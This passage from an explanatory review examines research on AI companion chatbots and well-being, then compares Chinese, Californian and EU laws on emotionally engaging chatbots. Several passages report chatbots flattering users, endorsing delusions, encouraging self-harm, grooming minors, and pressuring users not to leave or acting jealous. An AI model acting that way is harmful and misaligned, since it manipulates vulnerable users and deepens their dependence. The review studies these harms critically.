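Surveys can include people who have used AI companions for years, which trials can't easily do. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

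Only 12% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those whose main reason was companionship reported lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48 and a plausible range from −0.70 to −0.25. The association was also negative for two other measures of companionship, one based on people's descriptions and one on their chats.

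Among people who mainly wanted companionship from a chatbot, those who told it more personal things had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.30. Among people who mainly wanted something else, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.08. The companionship group had only about 130 people, and the difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers used people's descriptions, instead of their stated reason, to identify who wanted companionship.

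Stanford University (2026) calls the result striking because disclosure usually goes with better well-being in human relationships. But of the donated chats in which people revealed most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. This suggests a simpler explanation than harm from disclosure, which is that people tell a chatbot about such things because they are already suffering. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than a survey taken at one moment can support.

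In the same data, people who used Character.AI more intensively had higher well-being overall, but this finding calls for similar caution. The intensity scale combined time spent with questions about how attached people felt to their chatbots and how much the chatbots were part of their daily lives. People who feel good about their lives may also feel good about their hobbies, including chatbots, and so score higher on the scale.

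Many participants had few close friends or relatives, and those with the fewest were the most likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this companionship made up for a small social circle. Many users still said that chatbots had given them emotional support, eased their loneliness and improved their mood. Others described using chatbots excessively and withdrawing from people.

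These accounts are evidence of what people value, but they can't establish what would have happened without the chatbots. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. The same systems were associated with good outcomes for some and bad outcomes for others. The researchers suggest that the chatbots intensified whatever emotional state a person was already in. That would fit a system that adapts to its user, but 30 interviews can't rule out that people who were already doing well just continued to do well.

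### Does loneliness come first?

Following the same people over time can help show what comes first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using the service.

People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so a year later, and used them more for companionship. Their earlier use was linked to lower well-being at the second survey indirectly, through their current use, and these associations were small, between −0.02 and −0.03. Earlier use did not directly predict lower well-being once the researchers accounted for well-being at the first survey. Heavier current users also spent less time with people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

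That pattern could arise because chatbots displaced human company or because people who had lost friends during the year turned to chatbots. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being together, so the order of events within the year is unknown. The 63% who did not reply may also have fared differently from those who did.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. PsyPost reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness may lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company may then make them lonelier. If both are true, a correlation measured at a single moment will overstate how much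 chatbots increase loneliness, because part of the correlation comes from lonely people seeking them out.

This circle could exist even if a chatbot never adapted to its users. Adaptation could strengthen it by making the chatbot more comforting, or weaken it if the chatbot used information about a user to encourage them to call a friend.

### What usage data can show

Alongside the MIT trial, OpenAI analysed almost 40 million interactions with ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *Lonely people are even sadder after using chatbots, research finds* reports that OpenAI also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months and surveyed 4,076 users about how ChatGPT made them feel. People who felt lonelier after heavy use tended to have been lonely already.

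A company's records can show how common something is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025 for signs of what it calls disempowerment. One sign is reality distortion potential, the risk that a conversation will leave the user with false beliefs about the world.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Conversations where this seemed to have actually happened were rarer still. The risk was concentrated in personal conversations. Software development, which made up about 40% of use, carried little risk.

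Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Those totals count conversations, so the same person can be counted more than once. They also assume that other chatbots have users and failures like Claude's, which is doubtful given the large differences between models in *DelusionEval*.

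The vulnerability figure describes the people using the chatbot, not its effect on them. A crisis line would have a much higher share of vulnerable callers without having made them vulnerable. The reality distortion figure is more relevant to adaptation because it concerns how the chatbot responded to users' beliefs. But the analysis does not compare those beliefs with what the same users would have come to believe without Claude.

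### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

Reports of suicide and delusion start with a person who came to harm and work backwards to their conversations with a chatbot. Families have brought lawsuits after the deaths of young users, which Kirk and colleagues say have prompted urgent changes to chatbots' safeguards. Tappin also mentions lawsuits that link chatbots to loneliness, emotional dependence and, in several cases, suicide. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and a company does not accept them by changing its product.

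Some facts about the products are firmer. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions, though this admission doesn't establish that the model's replies injured a particular person. Zhang and colleagues cite documented incidents on character-based platforms in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or disordered eating, or groomed underage users. Chat records can prove that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, but they can't show on their own whether the person would otherwise have been safe.

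Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the risks Replika posed to minors, and in 2025 Italy fined the app's parent company, Luka, €5 million. Boles reports that the app remains banned there. Neither the fine nor the ban is a finding that Replika made a user ill.

The real chats behind *DelusionEval* show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion message after message, adapting to the user as a friend or doctor probably would not. The chats can't show how often this happens or whether the delusion would have developed anyway. People whose conversations went badly are also much more likely to share them with researchers than people whose chatbot talked them out of a false belief.

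As with social media, small average effects in trials don't rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 in total, would die by suicide in a year without it. If the chatbot raised that risk by 1%, 100 more people would die, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, 100 fewer would. Kirk and colleagues note that some research credits chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. A four-week trial with 2,000 of these users would have only about a 1.5% chance of including a suicide, so its results could not show whether the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%.

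## Laws on emotionally engaging chatbots

China, California and the European Union all have laws that can apply to chatbots people become attached to. China requires companies to look for signs of dependence in users. California mainly protects children and people who express suicidal thoughts. The EU bans manipulation only under certain conditions, so the ban probably doesn't cover most companion chatbots. Trials have not shown conclusively how often attachment to a chatbot does harm.

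### China's measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments for a month. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) covered any product that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had begun with controls on online content and now extended to psychological harm. It warned that the draft's impact would depend on whether the rules applied only to companion apps or to nearly all chatbots.

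The regulator and four other government bodies issued a narrower final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rules now cover only "sustained" emotional interaction, according to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction. The text doesn't define "sustained", so it is unclear whether the rules cover a work assistant that someone confides in every night.

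The measures bar companies from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. They also ban excessive flattery, but only where it both makes users emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships.

Other duties depend on how a particular user behaves:

| What the company observes | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time, and repeat this every two hours |
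| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Display a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI |
| Extreme emotional swings | Produce calming replies that encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or serious financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| A request to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |

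De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. The last rule would prohibit this behaviour.

Children under 18 may not have virtual partners or relatives. Companies need a parent's consent to offer other emotional companionship to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with optional time limits and let parents block particular characters.

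The rules encourage companionship for older people but require companies to warn them clearly about risks. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She also asks an AI assistant on her phone whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. Her questions are practical, which shows how hard it can be to tell a useful habit from an emotional bond.

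A company needs a safety assessment before it launches a service, and another if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. That is a small sum for a large company, so the authorities' power to suspend a service is the more serious threat.

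### The services that closed

Companies removed the companions from several of China's largest chatbots before the rules took effect. Tencent withdrew Yuanbao's companion feature in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). On 3 July ByteDance announced that custom characters on Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba gave Qwen users only six days' notice for some characters. ByteDance let Doubao users view their data until 15 October, while Qwen users were to lose their past conversations along with the characters.

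The measures require advance notice before a service closes but set no minimum notice period. They also give users the right to copy their chat records, but do not specify how long that right lasts after the service closes.

Besides romantic partners, the companies removed characters that people had used for language learning and for writing scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Agents that shop or make bookings were not affected.

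The rules did not require these closures, since adults may still have companions. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app. One likely reason is that a company can check ages and monitor for dependence more easily in a specialised app than in an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for everything. But users' characters don't move with them to the new app. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a woman named Li Linlin who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. At least in the short term, the law caused the same kind of grief as the changes to Replika and ChatGPT, although it was meant to reduce emotional dependence.

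### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a platform with such a chatbot available to a user in the state.

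California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what a system can do, so the definition could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as a companion character such as Ani. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or technical help, game characters that talk only about the game, and some smart speakers. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over borderline cases, such as whether a customer's repeated contacts with a bot amount to a sustained relationship.

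Operators have three main duties to all users. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must have a published protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep sexual images away from them. These duties don't apply if a child has convinced the operator that they are an adult.

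From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without any information that identifies users. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California enacted a much stricter law for children, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it.

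The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), directly regulates how chatbots adapt to users. From July 2027, memory and push notifications must be off by default on children's accounts, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and over. Sessions are limited to one hour, and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing the following with a child:

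- simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often

If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The text lets the operator choose between these responses to a threat, although Lecher describes an alert to parents as mandatory. Once the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable.

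Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $150 million. Families can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

Adam's Law also deletes the section of SB 243 on known minors. The bill does not delay the deletion, so the three-hour reminders may lapse some months before the new limits begin.

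### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU has no law specifically about companions. Its AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, which are not binding, as Radel-Cormann notes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system must meet four conditions together:

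1. **Someone supplies or uses the system in the EU.** Any companion app on sale there meets this condition.
2. **It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend, according to DLA Piper (2025). Appealing openly to reason and emotion, while explaining what the system does, counts as lawful persuasion.
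3. **The technique materially distorts behaviour.** It must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The company need not have intended this effect.
4. **Significant harm results or is reasonably likely.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm.

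Ordinary engagement design can fail any of the last three conditions. A feed that ranks by watch time doesn't obviously deceive anyone. Someone who stays for another half hour may have wanted to, and regulators would need evidence of what that person would have done otherwise. Even with that evidence, a lost half hour is not significant harm. The Commission treats dark patterns (interfaces designed to trick or pressure people) as covered only when significant harm is likely.

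*Recital 29*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, warns of techniques that impair people's "autonomy, decision-making and free choices". This is close to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, except that the Act's ban also requires significant harm. Without that condition, the ban might cover much ordinary advertising, but the condition also leaves companies free to manipulate people in ways that do them less harm.

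### One user under three laws

Suppose a 40-year-old woman talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night and tells it that she can't stop. She knows it is an AI and has never mentioned suicide.

| Event | China | California | EU ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes two hours | Time reminder | No duty | No duty |
| She says she can't stop | Notice that the replies come from an AI | No duty | No duty |
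| She says goodbye and it begs her to stay | Breach of the exit rule | No specific rule | Possible evidence of manipulation |
| She later mentions suicide | Intervention, and a call to her emergency contact if the danger is clear | Referral to a crisis service | No specific duty |

China gives her the most protection, but its rules don't limit how long an adult can use a chatbot. The required notice would tell her something she already knows. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about flattery did not significantly reduce its influence, so there is little reason to expect a pop-up to help her much. The ban on obstructing users who try to leave might help her more, because it changes how the chatbot behaves.

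From July 2027, a California rule written for children could also limit adults' chatbot use. Under Adam's Law, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult's sessions would then end after one hour, and their daily use after two hours, until the operator knew they were an adult. These limits would apply whether or not the user had asked for help.

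In the EU, the outcome depends mainly on how the companion keeps her talking. If it is only pleasant company, it probably doesn't meet the second condition. If it has instructions to act jealous, like those reported for Ani, a regulator could argue that the technique is purposefully manipulative. Her statement that she can't stop suggests impaired control, but it doesn't show that the jealousy caused it, because she might have become just as attached to a chatbot that didn't act jealous. The regulator would also need evidence of significant harm, such as a lost job or illness from lack of sleep.

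### Protection that requires monitoring

Xinhua (2026) lists the duty to detect emotional distress alongside users' control over their personal data, but the two conflict. Before a company could respond to signs that the woman in the example is becoming dependent, its software would have to track her hours of use and interpret what she writes, probably over several weeks. China's rules also require companies to collect her age and an emergency contact, so the software's conclusions would be about an identifiable person.

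The privacy objection to monitoring users for distress or dependence is that it creates a record of their worst moments, which a company could misuse or lose. A company could also use a dependence score to keep dependent users talking. People may hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot if they fear that it will contact their family, and some have good reason to fear their family. If the condition being detected is rare, most alarms could be false, as with the voice detectors.

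The argument for safety monitoring is that the chatbot already processes every message to answer it. A company that adapts its replies to a user's sadness can hardly claim that noticing a suicide threat would be too intrusive. Legislators can also restrict what companies do with the information. China's rules bar companies from sharing conversations with third parties without consent, and from training models on sensitive personal data unless the user separately agrees or another law allows it. Adam's Law requires a chatbot's memory to be off by default for children but still allows the use of information needed for their safety.

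These limits address concerns about commercial misuse better than concerns about the state. China's measures also forbid content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and they require companies to keep logs and cooperate with inspections. Users there have reason to doubt that a system built to detect despair will be used only for that purpose.

The objection is much weaker for some duties than for others. To remind users after two hours, a company only has to time the session, and to follow an exit rule, it only has to recognise when a user says goodbye. It can refer a user in crisis to help based on what they have just written, without telling anyone else. Inferring dependence from weeks of conversation is far more intrusive, yet China requires companies that detect it to do little more than show the user a notice. Letting adults set their own time limits and ask for help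 keeping to them would be more proportionate.

Contacting other people is harder to justify than showing the user a message, so it should require clearer signs of danger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, another California proposal would have gone further by stopping the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had read a credible crisis message in context. A moderator might catch false alarms, but a stranger would read the conversation, and the user might get no reply at a dangerous moment.

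### Enforcement so far

The closures in China are the clearest effect of any of these laws, and the companies acted before the authorities had penalised anyone under the new rules. By early December 2026 there was no prominent public report of a fine under these rules, although regulators can also summon a company's managers for a warning.

SB 243 doesn't give any state agency the power to fine operators, so its enforcement depends on injured users suing. The best-known American lawsuits, against OpenAI and Character.AI, concern events before the law took effect. Prosecutors can enforce the main limits in Adam's Law from July 2027. However, the first independent audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

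No regulator or court in the EU is publicly known to have found a companion chatbot or a feed in breach of the ban on manipulation. Until one decides such a case, companies have only the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on when an affectionate chatbot breaks the law.
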